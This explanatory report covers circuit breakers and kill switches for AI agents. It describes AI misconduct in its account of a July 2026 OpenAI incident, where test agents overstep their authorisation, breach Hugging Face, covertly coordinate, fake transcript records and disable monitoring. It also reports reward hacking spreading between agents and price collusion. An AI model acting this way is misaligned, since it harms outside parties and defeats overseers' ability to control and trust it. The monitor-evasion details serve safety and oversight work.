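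If tokens last an hour and an administrator disables an agent ten minutes after it received one, the agent can keep using the token for another 50 minutes. Five-minute tokens would cut that to at most five minutes, but the agent would need a new token twelve times as often, and any failure of the identity system would interrupt its work sooner.

Okta's switch also has no automatic trigger. The company advises customers who want a fast response to set up their own alerts and keep written instructions for whoever receives them.

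### The software circuit breaker

Programmers had circuit breakers long before they had AI agents. Michael Nygard popularised the pattern in *Release It!* (2007), a book about keeping large software systems running. The pattern is meant for programs that depend on another service, such as a shop's website that calls a payment service. If the payment service fails, thousands of requests can pile up waiting for it and bring down the website too.

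A breaker between the two has three states. When it is "closed", like a closed electrical circuit, it passes requests to the payment service and counts failures. After, say, five failures in a row, it becomes "open" and refuses every request immediately, so the website doesn't have to wait and the payment service has time to recover. After perhaps 30 seconds, it becomes "half-open" and lets one request through as a test. The breaker closes if that request succeeds and opens again if it fails.

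This pattern needs two changes for agents. It counts technical failures, but an agent can do great harm without any. Each deletion in Yue's inbox ran without a technical error. The breaker therefore has to measure what the agent is doing, such as how many emails it has deleted. The pattern also relies on problems going away with time. A payment service often recovers in 30 seconds, but waiting won't fix an agent that has lost its instructions or followed an attacker's.

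### An example: the refund agent

Suppose an online shop has an agent that handles refunds. The agent may refund up to $100 without approval, and it normally refunds about $1,200 an hour. The shop sets its circuit breaker to open when a refund would take the total for the past 60 minutes above $3,000.

At 2 p.m., a message spreads on social media with wording that makes the agent treat any product as recalled and refund it without a return. The agent starts sending a $50 refund every 20 seconds, or $150 a minute. Older refunds drop out of the 60-minute total at $20 a minute, so the total rises by $130 a minute. It climbs from $1,200 to the $3,000 limit in about 14 minutes. By then the agent has sent 41 refunds worth $2,050, and the breaker blocks the next one.

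| State | What the agent may do | What ends the state |
|---|---|---|
| Closed | Answer customers and send refunds up to $100 | A refund that would take the hourly total above $3,000 |
| Open | Answer customers and pass refund requests to staff | A member of staff finds and fixes the cause |
| Half-open | Propose refunds, which staff check before sending | Enough correct refunds to close the breaker, or one wrong refund to open it |

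The breaker doesn't reverse the 41 refunds already sent. The shop can use its log to find them, cancel any that the payment company hasn't processed yet and ask the other customers to return the goods or the money. It will probably have to write off some of the $2,050. If the shop had held every refund for an hour, it could still cancel all 41, but honest customers would have to wait an hour longer for their money. Such a delay is a simple form of rollback, Chan, Wei and colleagues' term for a mechanism that undoes an agent's actions.

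The halt can also cause a new error. If it comes after the agent has sent a refund but before the agent has recorded the payment, the agent may send the refund again when it restarts. The usual protection is to give each refund a unique number so that the payment company rejects the second attempt.

Before the restart, staff change the refund tool so that it checks the shop's own records for a return, whatever the customer has written. The breaker then becomes half-open, and staff check some of the agent's refunds. If the agent still gets 20% of refunds wrong, the chance that ten in a row are correct is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%, so ten checks will probably reveal the problem. If it gets 5% wrong, the chance is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, so ten checks will probably miss it. Staff would need to check 59 refunds to bring that chance below 5%. A shop that doesn't want to check that many could check ten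 and restart with a lower limit, such as $1,500 an hour.

The limit will sometimes block honest refunds and sometimes miss fraud. After Christmas, honest customers might return $3,500 worth of presents in an hour and trigger the breaker, which the shop could avoid by raising the limit for that week. A fraudster who takes an extra $1,000 an hour brings the hourly total to only $2,200, so the breaker never triggers, although the shop loses $24,000 a day. A second limit over a longer period would help. The shop normally refunds $28,800 in 24 hours, so a limit of $40,000 over any 24 hours would stop this fraud after about 11 hours.

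### MuleSoft's Agent Kill Switch

Companies can also buy stop controls, such as MuleSoft's Agent Kill Switch, which went on general sale in 2026. It works through "model proxies", programs that relay agents' requests to language models. When the proxy blocks an agent's requests, the agent can't get its next command from the model.

MuleSoft's switch can halt anything from a single request to a customer's entire account. The company contrasts this with platforms that can stop an agent only by shutting down the machine it runs on, along with every healthy agent on that machine. Customers can choose a soft stop, which lets work in progress finish, or a hard stop, which cuts the agent off at once. MuleSoft also claims that the switch immediately revokes an agent's tokens, that no proxy will carry a quarantined agent's traffic, and that a single command restores the agent to its exact earlier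 state, so a false alarm interrupts work for only a few seconds.

MuleSoft's *Detect and Contain Rogue Agents* describes a quarantine feature that works only on gateways that customers manage themselves. Customers have to install it separately on each model proxy, and it blocks an agent only from proxies that have it. An agent with another route to a model could keep working.

A second component looks for suspicious behaviour, such as leaks of personal data, but only if the customer has given it at least one rule. It flags the agent for a person to review and does not quarantine anything automatically, so the speed of the halt depends mostly on how quickly someone looks at the flag. A reviewer who took an hour would stop the refund agent much later than the shop's simple $3,000 limit would.

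The claim about restoring an agent's exact state covers only the agent, not the effects of its actions. Restoring the refund agent wouldn't bring back the money, and the restored state might include the customer message that misled the agent.

MuleSoft says that each halt leaves a "hash-chained" record of who ordered it and what it affected. Each entry in such a record contains a short code calculated from the previous entry, so if someone alters an old entry, the code stored in the next one no longer matches. Someone who controls the whole log could still hide the tampering by recalculating all the later codes, so a copy should be kept elsewhere.

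In November 2026, the security company CrowdStrike launched a similar product that can cut an agent off from its models. Controls over the agent's identities, apps and cloud machines were still in development, according to EconoTimes' *CrowdStrike Launches AI Kill Switch as Wider Agent Controls Remain in Development* (2026). Until a product has those controls too, a program that the agent has already started can keep running without the model.

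### Official frameworks and the EU's stop requirement

On January 22, 2026, Singapore published the first government framework specifically for companies that use AI agents, according to its digital ministry's announcement, *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (MDDI, 2026). The framework advises companies to limit an agent's tools and data beforehand, decide at which points a person must approve its actions, test and monitor it, and train the people who use it. Fintech News Singapore reports that the framework also warns that people may trust a system too much because it has worked well in the past. Yue's weeks with the test inbox are an example of this.

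The framework is voluntary, but organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do, according to Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI*. A company therefore cannot escape responsibility by blaming its algorithm, which the researcher Kate Crawford calls "accountability laundering". Ahmed (2026), in *The world’s largest tech gathering is talking about ‘accountability laundering’*, reports that Crawford discussed Yue's case at an industry conference in March and called for audits that trace what went wrong and who was responsible.

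In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) started an AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026. Its early work includes a paper on how to identify agents and authorise what they do. NIST's standards are generally voluntary.

The European Union's AI Act goes further and makes a stop control compulsory for high-risk AI systems. Article 14 requires developers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, resist automation bias, and disregard or reverse its output. They must also be able to interrupt it with a "stop" button or a similar procedure that brings it to a halt "in a safe state".

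The duty was due to take effect for many systems in August 2026, but an amendment called the Digital Omnibus postponed it, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). It will apply from December 2, 2027 to systems in sensitive areas such as hiring, credit scoring and critical infrastructure, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices.

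Most everyday agents will probably fall outside the law even then. Yue's email assistant and the refund agent are not in a high-risk category, but an agent that screens job applicants is. For agents the law covers, the developer would have to work out what a safe state is for the task and make sure the stop procedure leads there.

### Sudden stops and narrower access

Many businesses object to kill switches because other work depends on the agent. If an agent that assigns hospital beds stops without warning, patients wait in corridors. ServiceNow, which sells business process software, argues for a graduated response that takes into account the risk, the agent's permissions and the process it supports (Anthony, 2026, *ServiceNow says AI agent kill switches need business context*). The company has a commercial interest in this argument because it sells tools of this kind, but the reasoning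 holds up in many cases.

The previous section's rule for when a halt is worth its cost applies to the refund agent. Suppose an unstopped attack would cost the shop $10,000. Shutting the agent down completely would prevent the whole loss but cost $1,000 in lost business if the alarm were false. Blocking only its refunds would prevent 90% of the loss and cost $100 if the alarm were false. Blocking refunds is then better than doing nothing when the probability of an attack is above 100 / (100 + 9,000), or about 1%. A complete shutdown is better than blocking refunds only when the probability is above about 47%, because it costs $900 more in a false alarm and saves only $1,000 more in a real attack. Between 1% and 47%, the shop should block refunds and keep the agent running.

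The result depends heavily on how much of the loss the narrower measure prevents. If the agent has a second credential that can also send refunds, blocking the first might prevent only 30% of the loss, and a complete shutdown is then better above about 11%. Narrowing access in steps therefore suits an agent whose permissions the company knows well. It is riskier for an agent that may have found other ways to act, since each step gives it more time to use them.

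Graduated responses can also be too slow. A soft stop lets an agent finish what it is doing, which is right for a transfer of patient records but would have let Yue's agent complete its deletions. Someone who has to choose between stops during an incident may choose badly or hesitate. MuleSoft advises customers to decide beforehand what a soft and a hard stop mean for each important agent, and to practise stopping and restoring an agent that isn't doing real work.

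## The July 2026 OpenAI agent incident and the company's new pause rule

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and then into some of OpenAI's own research computers. Nobody had told them to attack either company. OpenAI's staff saw warning signs from late May but did not permanently shut the agents down until late July. OpenAI now expects staff to pause an activity after a severe alarm unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

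Two accounts appeared on August 26. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) summarises the company's longer technical report. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, studied the agents' messages and reasoning during six days at OpenAI. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, METR's partner in the investigation.

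### A test with impossible tasks

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a cybersecurity test with 898 tasks. In each task, an agent must break into a program through a specific flaw and retrieve a piece of data called a flag. OpenAI wanted to measure the models' full ability, so it left out some of the safeguards it uses for customers. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available.

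Some of the tasks probably have no solution. The set included 198 tasks that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another. Agents with impossible tasks and large budgets kept looking for ways to pass without doing the task as intended, which researchers call reward hacking.

Wijk and colleagues found that the agents worked out within hours how to produce the flags. However, the agents expected the scoring program to reject any flag obtained without using the intended flaw, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

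### The warnings before the break-in

OpenAI meant each agent to work alone. During a training run on May 12, an agent left a note on a shared server that supplied software packages, asking other agents for a missing file. Others found the note and started using the server as a message board. By May 26, agents had also reached the internet without permission.

An internal team noticed both kinds of behaviour in late May. Halting the training then might have changed what the research model learned, because it was still being trained. OpenAI later found that serious cases of unauthorised communication rose sharply during one of the training runs that contributed to the model. The leaders who handled the next security incident, in July, still did not know about the message board.

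On June 26, agents gained administrator control of the package server. A security tool raised an alarm the next day, and staff correctly traced the activity to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using the server to exchange messages and reach other parts of the network. The staff on call advised that the run did not need to stop, and they let it continue. OpenAI has since begun to define which behaviour requires a response and who can order a halt, which suggests that the staff on call had little guidance.

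The agents' heavy use of the server made it fail on July 4. While restoring it the next day, staff found an administrator account that nobody had authorised. They took the server offline, cancelled the agents' credentials and rebuilt the server, which also erased the message board. Cybersecurity evaluations resumed on July 7.

The weak point this time was the restart of the evaluation. Staff had closed the route the agents had used to take control of the server, but the people in charge had not understood that the agents were working together. An agent reached the internet again just after midnight UTC on July 8, and agents had a new message board by that afternoon. If staff had been required to explain the agents' behaviour as well as fix the server before restarting, the evaluation would probably have stayed off longer.

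### The break-in at Hugging Face

Three hours after the first message on what became the main message board, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By July 13, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had joined the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI's report doesn't include a count of the attacking agents, but the company confirmed METR's figure of about 700, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026).

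On July 10, an agent found 14 working Hugging Face credentials on the public internet and shared them on the board. At 04:38 UTC on July 11, a Hugging Face server returned confidential data to an agent, and by about 16:00 agents were running their own commands on Hugging Face's servers. They eventually ran commands on 41 servers and downloaded four private collections of code.

The clearest signal was in the agents' chain of thought, the text a model writes as it works through a problem. "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra," one agent wrote. OpenAI already had monitors that read such text but did not run them on these evaluations. The agents could also have warned a person. Wijk and colleagues found three to six agents that considered doing so, and none that tried. Some noted that they had no way to report the problem, so a reporting channel might have helped a little.

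A halt on the evening of July 8 would have stopped the board when it had a few dozen users. By July 11, a halt would have had to stop hundreds of agents and whatever they had left running on other companies' machines. Even at the start, stopping a single agent might have achieved little, because its work could continue without it. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) describes how the agent that created the board passed its work to a successor with a larger computing budget.

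The events of July 12 give some idea of how a partial halt would have worked. At about 01:30 UTC, a large share of the agents stopped at once, including all eleven that the investigators identified as the attack's most important coordinators. Wijk and colleagues do not know why but suspect that some outside process killed the agents unexpectedly. Activity fell sharply, but the remaining agents still had stolen credentials and the notes on the board, and about 23 hours later agents downloaded Hugging Face's source code.

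Hugging Face shut the agents out on July 13. The public broadcaster KQED reported that the company detected and stopped the intrusion without help, days before OpenAI connected the attack to its own test. Some agents mistook the lockout for a technical fault and waited for the service to recover.

But Hugging Face could protect only its own systems, and the agents at OpenAI kept running. When Hugging Face announced the break-in on July 16, OpenAI did not realise its own agents were responsible. It contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer, to find out whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

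### July 19 on OpenAI's own computers

Starting on July 13, agents again turned to OpenAI's internal network. OpenAI treats this as separate from the events that led to the Hugging Face break-in. Its timeline for July 19 shows how much the agents did between the first alarm and the first halt.

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:03 | A security tool raises an alarm about unusual activity linked to the package server |
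| 14:43 | Agents use stolen credentials to read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the security tool itself |
| 15:59 | Agents gain full control of the machine that runs the package server |
| 16:48 | An agent creates a new administrator account |
| 17:37 | Staff begin to stop the ExploitGym runs |

Five and a half hours passed between the alarm and the first halt. Some of that day's agents ran on a different internal model from the one behind the Hugging Face attack. They found a stolen key and code that earlier agents had left on the server, and used them to regain administrator access. Stopping the earlier agents without removing the key and code would therefore not have prevented this.

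The full shutdown took much longer. In the first hours of July 20, staff removed 22 administrator accounts created by agents and disabled 311 storage areas the agents had used for messages. Later that day, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and contacted the company, which confirmed the connection. By July 23, OpenAI believed it had shut down every use of the research model and closely related models, but on July 29 it found another version still running.

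### How the 30-minute rule works

OpenAI now requires chain-of-thought monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in an evaluation or in reinforcement learning (training by trial and error). The monitors check the model's reasoning and actions for problems such as deception, data theft or attempts to get around security. OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a monitor finding something worrying, and the most severe alarms page staff at any hour. They may end the experiment immediately, and are expected to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

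The rule reverses the burden of proof. On June 27, staff let the run continue because they saw no need to stop it. Under the new rule, a similar alarm that OpenAI classed as severe would lead to a pause unless staff could show that it was false.

On July 19, the rule could have halted the agents well before they read the 956 secrets. If staff had received a page within 30 minutes of the 12:03 alarm and paused the agents within another 30 minutes, the halt would have come by 13:03. But staff must first know what to pause, and they linked that alarm to ExploitGym only after investigating. OpenAI is developing tools to find and stop all runs of a particular evaluation or type of agent, which would make it easier to order a broad halt before an investigation is complete.

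Dubach, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, puts the attack at about 17,600 recovered actions over roughly four and a half days, an average of 2.7 a minute, or about 80 in 30 minutes. In July, more than eleven hours passed between the first leak of confidential data from Hugging Face and the first command on its servers. A 30-minute delay would therefore have been acceptable, but a faster attack might be over before anyone had finished checking the alarm.

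OpenAI is therefore also working on a way to end evaluations automatically if the staff it pages do not respond. It eventually aims to make shutdown fully automatic in severe cases. In August it was still working out how severe each kind of behaviour was and who could approve a restart. Who approves a restart matters as much as the speed of the halt, because the wrong restart decision on July 7 had let the agents resume.

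### What the "more than a day" claim can show

OpenAI says its current monitoring system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. If the breach began at 04:38 on July 11, the alert would have come at least five hours before an agent found the Hugging Face credentials, and halting the agents promptly would have prevented the break-in.

The claim is plausible because the agents wrote openly about what they were doing. It also supports OpenAI's decision to extend monitoring to evaluations, since a monitor cannot detect anything in a run it does not cover. But OpenAI tested the system on an attack it had already studied. During the investigation, OpenAI improved its monitors' ability to detect the kinds of behaviour involved, and it does not say how much of that improvement is in the system it tested. A fairer test would use incidents that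 the monitor's developers had never seen.

OpenAI also does not report a false alarm rate. A monitor that flagged every run would have caught this attack too, but it would have been useless. An alert also does not guarantee a halt, as the events of June 27 showed.

The "more than a day" figure also applies only to the Hugging Face breach. Agents broke into an application belonging to a customer of the cloud company Modal on July 9, about 44 hours before that breach. An alert 30 hours before the Hugging Face breach would have been too late for that customer.

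No outsider has tested the claim in the published investigation. OpenAI's agreement with Wijk and colleagues left the effectiveness of the company's safeguards and its plans to improve them out of scope. Most of the researchers' evidence covers only July 7 to 13.

### Why most alarms may be false

Suppose a company runs 1,000,000 agent tasks a day and 10 of them are dangerous. Its monitor catches 90% of the dangerous tasks and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others. That produces 9 true alarms and about 1,000 false ones, so only 0.9% of the alarms are true. If staff spend 30 minutes on each alarm, reviewing them all takes about 505 hours a day, or about 63 eight-hour shifts.

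The company could reduce the false-alarm rate tenfold, to 0.01%. It could also add a second check before an alarm reaches staff. Suppose this check confirms 90% of true alarms but only 5% of false ones.

| Monitoring | True alarms a day | False alarms a day | Share that are real | Staff hours a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original monitor | 9 | 1,000 | 0.9% | 505 |
| One-tenth as many false alarms | 9 | 100 | 8.3% | 55 |
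| Original monitor with a second check | 8.1 | 50 | 14% | 29 |
| Both improvements | 8.1 | 5 | 62% | 7 |

The second check saves staff a lot of work, but the company misses an average of 1.9 dangerous runs a day rather than one. The check also helps much less if it often makes the same mistakes as the first, as with plant sensors that share a fault. If it confirmed half of the false alarms, staff would still have to review about 500 false alarms a day, and only 1.6% of the alarms they reviewed would be real.

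Because so few alarms are real, reviewers may start to dismiss them. With the original monitor, a reviewer who dismissed every alarm without reading it would be right more than 99% of the time. The 30-minute rule counters this by making a pause the default, but if the company has too few reviewers, the rule will pause hundreds of harmless runs.

Pausing on every alarm from the original monitor may still be worthwhile. By the rule for halts given earlier, it is if an unstopped danger does more than about 111 times as much harm as a false pause (1,000 / 9). With a tenth as many false alarms, the figure is about 11. Pausing a single run would easily meet that test, but pausing an evaluation with tens of thousands of agents might not.

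Dangerous runs may also come in clusters, as they did in July, so a company can base a pause on the total number of alarms. In an evaluation with 20,000 runs, the original monitor would normally raise about 20 false alarms. If 50 agents started misusing a message board, it would flag about 45 of them, bringing the total to about 65. A breaker set to pause the evaluation at 40 alarms would stop it without anyone deciding which alarms were real. A software fault that affected every run could trigger the same breaker, but the company would probably want to pause the evaluation then anyway.

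### When agents can interfere with the monitor

In tests, laboratories' monitors have missed a substantial share of simulated sabotage. The July agents also tried to falsify the records of their actions. Wijk and colleagues found faked commands or results in about 7% of the transcripts they examined. In one test, an agent appeared to run a harmless command but ran a hidden one instead. The cases they found were small experiments that the agents meant to use against the scoring program, not people.

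OpenAI says none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its monitors see. That is hard to reconcile with the faked material in the transcripts it gave the investigators, unless its monitors use a different record. The agents did not alter their chain of thought, so a monitor could still have read their plans. Monitors would lose this protection if agents also learned to hide their reasoning.

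The length of the transcripts is another difficulty. Many ran to millions of tokens, which are pieces of text averaging about three-quarters of a word. At 250 words a minute, a person can read 7,500 words in half an hour, or about 1% of a million-token transcript. Anyone trying to clear an alarm in 30 minutes will therefore have to rely heavily on an AI to select or summarize the text.

The investigators had to do the same. They used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, and found that it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reviewing. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to Hugging Face under a misleading description, and the AI reviewer did not make clear that this was deceptive. A monitor with the same tendency could lead staff to dismiss a real alarm.

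Agents may also be able to switch the monitor off. According to Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, OpenAI reported in October that agents used inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. A company can guard against this by running the monitor on machines the agents cannot reach and pausing the agents whenever the monitor stops reporting.

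### California's lawsuit

The AI Kill Switch Act followed in Congress, and on November 16 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco. The complaint alleges that OpenAI developed and tested its technology "without the safeguards and monitoring necessary to adequately protect the public", as quoted in AFP's *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face Hack* (2026). Bonta argues that this makes OpenAI a public nuisance under state law. He wants a judge to order the company to change its practices and give up any profits from them.

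OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told Boone that the lawsuit appears to single out the company for a problem that every major AI lab has identified. He also pointed to the published reports and stronger safeguards that followed the incident.

A central dispute is whether OpenAI could have foreseen the attack. California calls it "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). In its technical report, OpenAI attributes the attack to a "rare and unexpected confluence of events", including impossible tasks and unusually persistent models. But the report also shows that on June 27, two weeks before the break-in, staff had traced the agents' behaviour to the evaluation and let it continue.

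## Circuit breakers for large groups of interacting agents

Hundreds of agents took part in the July 2026 attack, so stopping one would probably have achieved little. *Distributional AGI Safety*, a December 2025 paper by Nenad Tomašev and four colleagues at Google DeepMind, proposes confining agents to supervised online markets with circuit breakers that can slow or halt the whole group. Researchers have since tested parts of this idea on small groups of agents, with mixed results.

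### How a group could become an AGI

The proposal starts from the "patchwork AGI" hypothesis, in which many specialised agents trade tasks and together can do most cognitive work, although none of them can alone. To produce a financial report, for example, one agent might ask a second to find company filings, a third to extract the revenue figures and a fourth to write code that analyses the trend.

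The argument is largely economic. The most capable models cost too much for most tasks, so companies have a reason to use cheaper specialized agents, and shared communication standards make it easier for those agents to find and hire one another. If someone then introduces a better program for distributing tasks among them, the group could suddenly become more capable without anyone training a new model, and safety tests of each model before release would miss the change.

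The evidence so far is mixed. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes 45 agents that shared a forum while they searched 15 software projects for security flaws. They found 266 flaws, compared with 21 for agents working separately, but they processed about four times as much text and could search more of the code. In the code that both sets of agents searched, they were about equally efficient. Groups did worse when agents depended on one another's work, and the games Anthropic asked them to build were consistently poor.

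The hypothesis also relied on the limits of single models. In 2025, most could not complete software tasks that take a person three hours. They have improved greatly since, which makes it more plausible that a single model will reach AGI first. Controls on groups could still be useful in that case, because several such systems might interact.

### A market with controlled exits

In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) use the term "sandbox economy" for a set of linked digital markets where agents trade with one another. Such an economy is "permeable" if trouble can spread between it and the human economy in either direction. They expect a highly permeable one to emerge unless people deliberately design something else.

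The DeepMind proposal is to build markets with few, guarded exits. Agents would get outside information only through approved channels, and a person would check payments, messages and code before they took effect outside. Each agent would have a registered identity linked to its legal owner. An agent that took on a risky task might have to put down a deposit, which it would lose if it behaved maliciously or negligently.

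A completely sealed market of agents would be safest but almost useless, since its value comes from what the agents achieve outside it. But every channel that lets them act outside can also let harm out, which *Distributional AGI Safety* calls the leakage problem. A capable group of agents could also manipulate its human checkers or send them more requests than they can handle.

### What the breakers would measure and halt

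*Distributional AGI Safety* lists several signals for its circuit breakers, including a rapid rise in transactions between agents, one group's unusual control of resources, and the rate at which agents create new tools. The mildest responses are to charge more for each transaction or cap the requests from particular agents or parts of the market. The most severe is to pause all "non-essential" agent activity. A halt automatically triggers an analysis of the problem, and full operation resumes only once someone has classified the problem and, if necessary, contained it.

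Separate controls deal with sudden gains in ability. If an agent starts creating new agents quickly, or its success rate on test tasks jumps, the market could quarantine it and limit its computing power. In an emergency, the market could also disable whole classes of tools, such as those that let agents modify themselves.

This design specifies signals, stopping actions and a restart rule, but not thresholds or which activity is essential. Tomašev and colleagues say more about who would decide. In their proposal, AI overseers would flag suspicious activity, a second automated system could temporarily freeze accounts or transactions, and human experts would judge only the most complex, novel or serious cases.

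### Why limits on single agents are not enough

A group of agents can be dangerous even if each member looks safe. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* gives the example of hackers who had Claude split an espionage campaign into harmless-looking tasks and pass them to other Claude agents. A monitor that saw only one task would have had little reason to stop it.

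Interacting agents can also fix prices. Anthropic had three to eight agents compete to sell the same product. With a private channel, the agents agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without one, they matched one another's prices to the penny by reading the public listings. No single price reveals this matching, so a monitor has to compare prices across agents.

Transaction volume can reveal other dangers. Suppose 10,000 people have agents that manage their savings, and in a normal hour 1% of the agents withdraw money from a certain bank. If the agents act independently, about 100 will withdraw each hour, and rarely more than 130. Then a false rumour leads 400 agents to withdraw $2,000 each within an hour. Every withdrawal is within the limit set by the agent's owner, but a breaker that monitored the total could pause withdrawals while someone checked the rumour.

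However, agents often don't act independently. In one of Anthropic's experiments, 18 of 30 agents built on the same model chose the same name, "mvp-game-loop", for their copy of the code. A harmless event, such as a better interest rate at another bank, could therefore also cause 400 withdrawals. Sudden similarity is a useful signal only if the threshold accounts for how similarly the agents normally behave.

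A third possible trigger is concentration, which economists often measure by adding up the squares of everyone's shares. If 100 agents each hold 1% of a market's computing power, the result is 100 × 0.01² = 0.01. If one company secretly controls 50 of them, the true figure is 0.5² + 50 × 0.01² = 0.255. A breaker set at 0.2 would trip only if the market knew who owned each agent, so this trigger depends on reliable identities.

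### Tests in simulated markets

*Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) tested group-level triggers in a market with two firms, each run by an agent. The firms repeatedly chose how much of two products to make and could raise their profits by each specialising in one. A program watched for simultaneous changes in output, unusually similar output, concentration and specialisation. It could warn a firm, fine it or suspend it for a few rounds.

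Severe collusion occurred in 50% of runs without controls, in 44% when the agents' instructions forbade it, and in 5.6% when a program enforced the rules. Across 90 runs, the program issued 303 warnings and 427 fines but only 12 suspensions. It withheld another 244 suspensions because the suspicious pattern had not lasted long enough. The result is good evidence for fines but weak evidence for halts. The researchers also judged success by concentration and specialisation, which the program punished directly, so the agents may partly have learned to keep those measures low. Profits fell by only 16%, and the fines may account for some of that fall.

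The researchers reason that collusion stops paying when *pS* ≥ Δπ, where *p* is the chance of a penalty, *S* is its expected size and Δπ is the extra profit from colluding. If collusion earns an extra $1,000 and the chance of a penalty is 20%, the penalty must be at least $5,000.

In *Soft-Label Governance for Distributional Safety in Multi-Agent Systems*, Aiersilan and Savitt (2026) tested where to set the threshold for a circuit breaker that temporarily froze an agent when the estimated harmfulness of its transactions rose too high. Their simulated market had three honest agents and four that were opportunistic, deceptive or hostile.

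| Breaker threshold | Average chance that a transaction is harmful | Total benefit to the agents |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 33.5% | 38 |
| 0.35 | 30.0% | 109 |
| 0.50 | 33.3% | 144 |
| 0.65 or 0.80 | 32.7% | 147 |

The strictest threshold did worst on both measures, perhaps because it also froze useful agents. A threshold of 0.35 reduced harm slightly but removed about a quarter of the benefit. Charging more for transactions is one of DeepMind's mild responses, but a 30% tax nearly halved the benefit and slightly increased harm. These agents followed fixed scripts, though, so they could not respond to a tax by behaving better.

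In another run, three of eight agents followed a script that kept them just below the breaker's threshold. The average chance of harm was 35.3%, compared with 30.0% in a different market without controls. To counter this kind of evasion, *Distributional AGI Safety* recommends hidden triggers that change over time. But agents are deterred only if they know they may lose money, so a market could publish its penalties and keep only the exact thresholds secret.

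Even a mild response can severely affect an agent. In *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), an experiment with buying and selling agents, buyers chose the first offer they received 60% to 100% of the time and almost never chose the third. In such a market, slowing a seller's replies by a few seconds could eliminate nearly all its sales.

### How cheating spreads

Agents can also copy bad behaviour from one another. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents, fixing the design and analysis of each experiment in advance. The agents received programming problems with one faulty test that a correct program would fail. They were told not to tailor code to the test and to report any task they could not complete. An agent cheated if it made the faulty test pass anyway, for example by writing the expected wrong answer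 into its program.

Of the agents working alone, 7% cheated. Agents in teams could see their teammates' earlier code and whether the system had accepted it. Of those that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Rejecting cheats helped only partly, because other agents could still learn from them how to pass the test. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them cheated too.

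Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents to see how far cheating could spread from one agent. Each agent could see the previous round's code from six neighbours, but not whether that code had been accepted. Each network included one planted cheater and 64 planted honest agents. When the honest agents gave no warning, the share of the other agents that cheated on the first problem rose from 11% to 30% in three rounds. When they warned that the test was faulty, the share was 12% by the same point. Across the networks, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

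Copying does not explain all of the cheating. Some agents cheated before any of their neighbours did, and in a separate experiment, seeing six honest teammates fail raised cheating from 0% to 14%. However, none of the 3,055 agents cheated when the networks moved on to a second problem.

All the network agents used one OpenAI model, and other models may behave differently. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, even after seeing an accepted cheat. But Vaid notes that Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) found in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* that an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did. Hu and colleagues also found that cheating can lead a system to send more tasks to the cheating agents. A market that rewards agents for passing automatic checks could therefore help cheating agents grow.

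### Isolating part of a network early

The networks show why it helps to isolate agents early. In half of Vaid's design, an agent's neighbours were also one another's neighbours, as in a close-knit team, and in the other half the links were random. If a cheat can pass only from neighbour to neighbour, one step per round, it could reach the following numbers of other agents.

| Rounds since the first cheat | Close-knit network | Random network |
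|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 6 |
| 2 | 18 | Up to 36 |
| 3 | 36 | Up to 186 |

After one round, a breaker could contain the cheat by isolating seven agents, including the original cheater. After three rounds in a random network, it might have to isolate 187. If isolating an agent costs $10, whether or not the cheat is real, and an uncontained cheat costs $10,000, isolating seven agents is worthwhile when the probability of a real cheat is above 0.7% (70 / 10,000), and isolating 187 is worthwhile when it is above about 19% (1,870 / 10,000). An early halt can therefore be justified by much weaker evidence.

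Barriers inside the market would also slow the spread. *Distributional AGI Safety* proposes dividing markets into smaller ones and routing requests between them through monitored gateways. In Vaid's experiment, 26% of agents cheated in close-knit networks, compared with 34% in random ones, but the experiment was too small to show that the difference was real.

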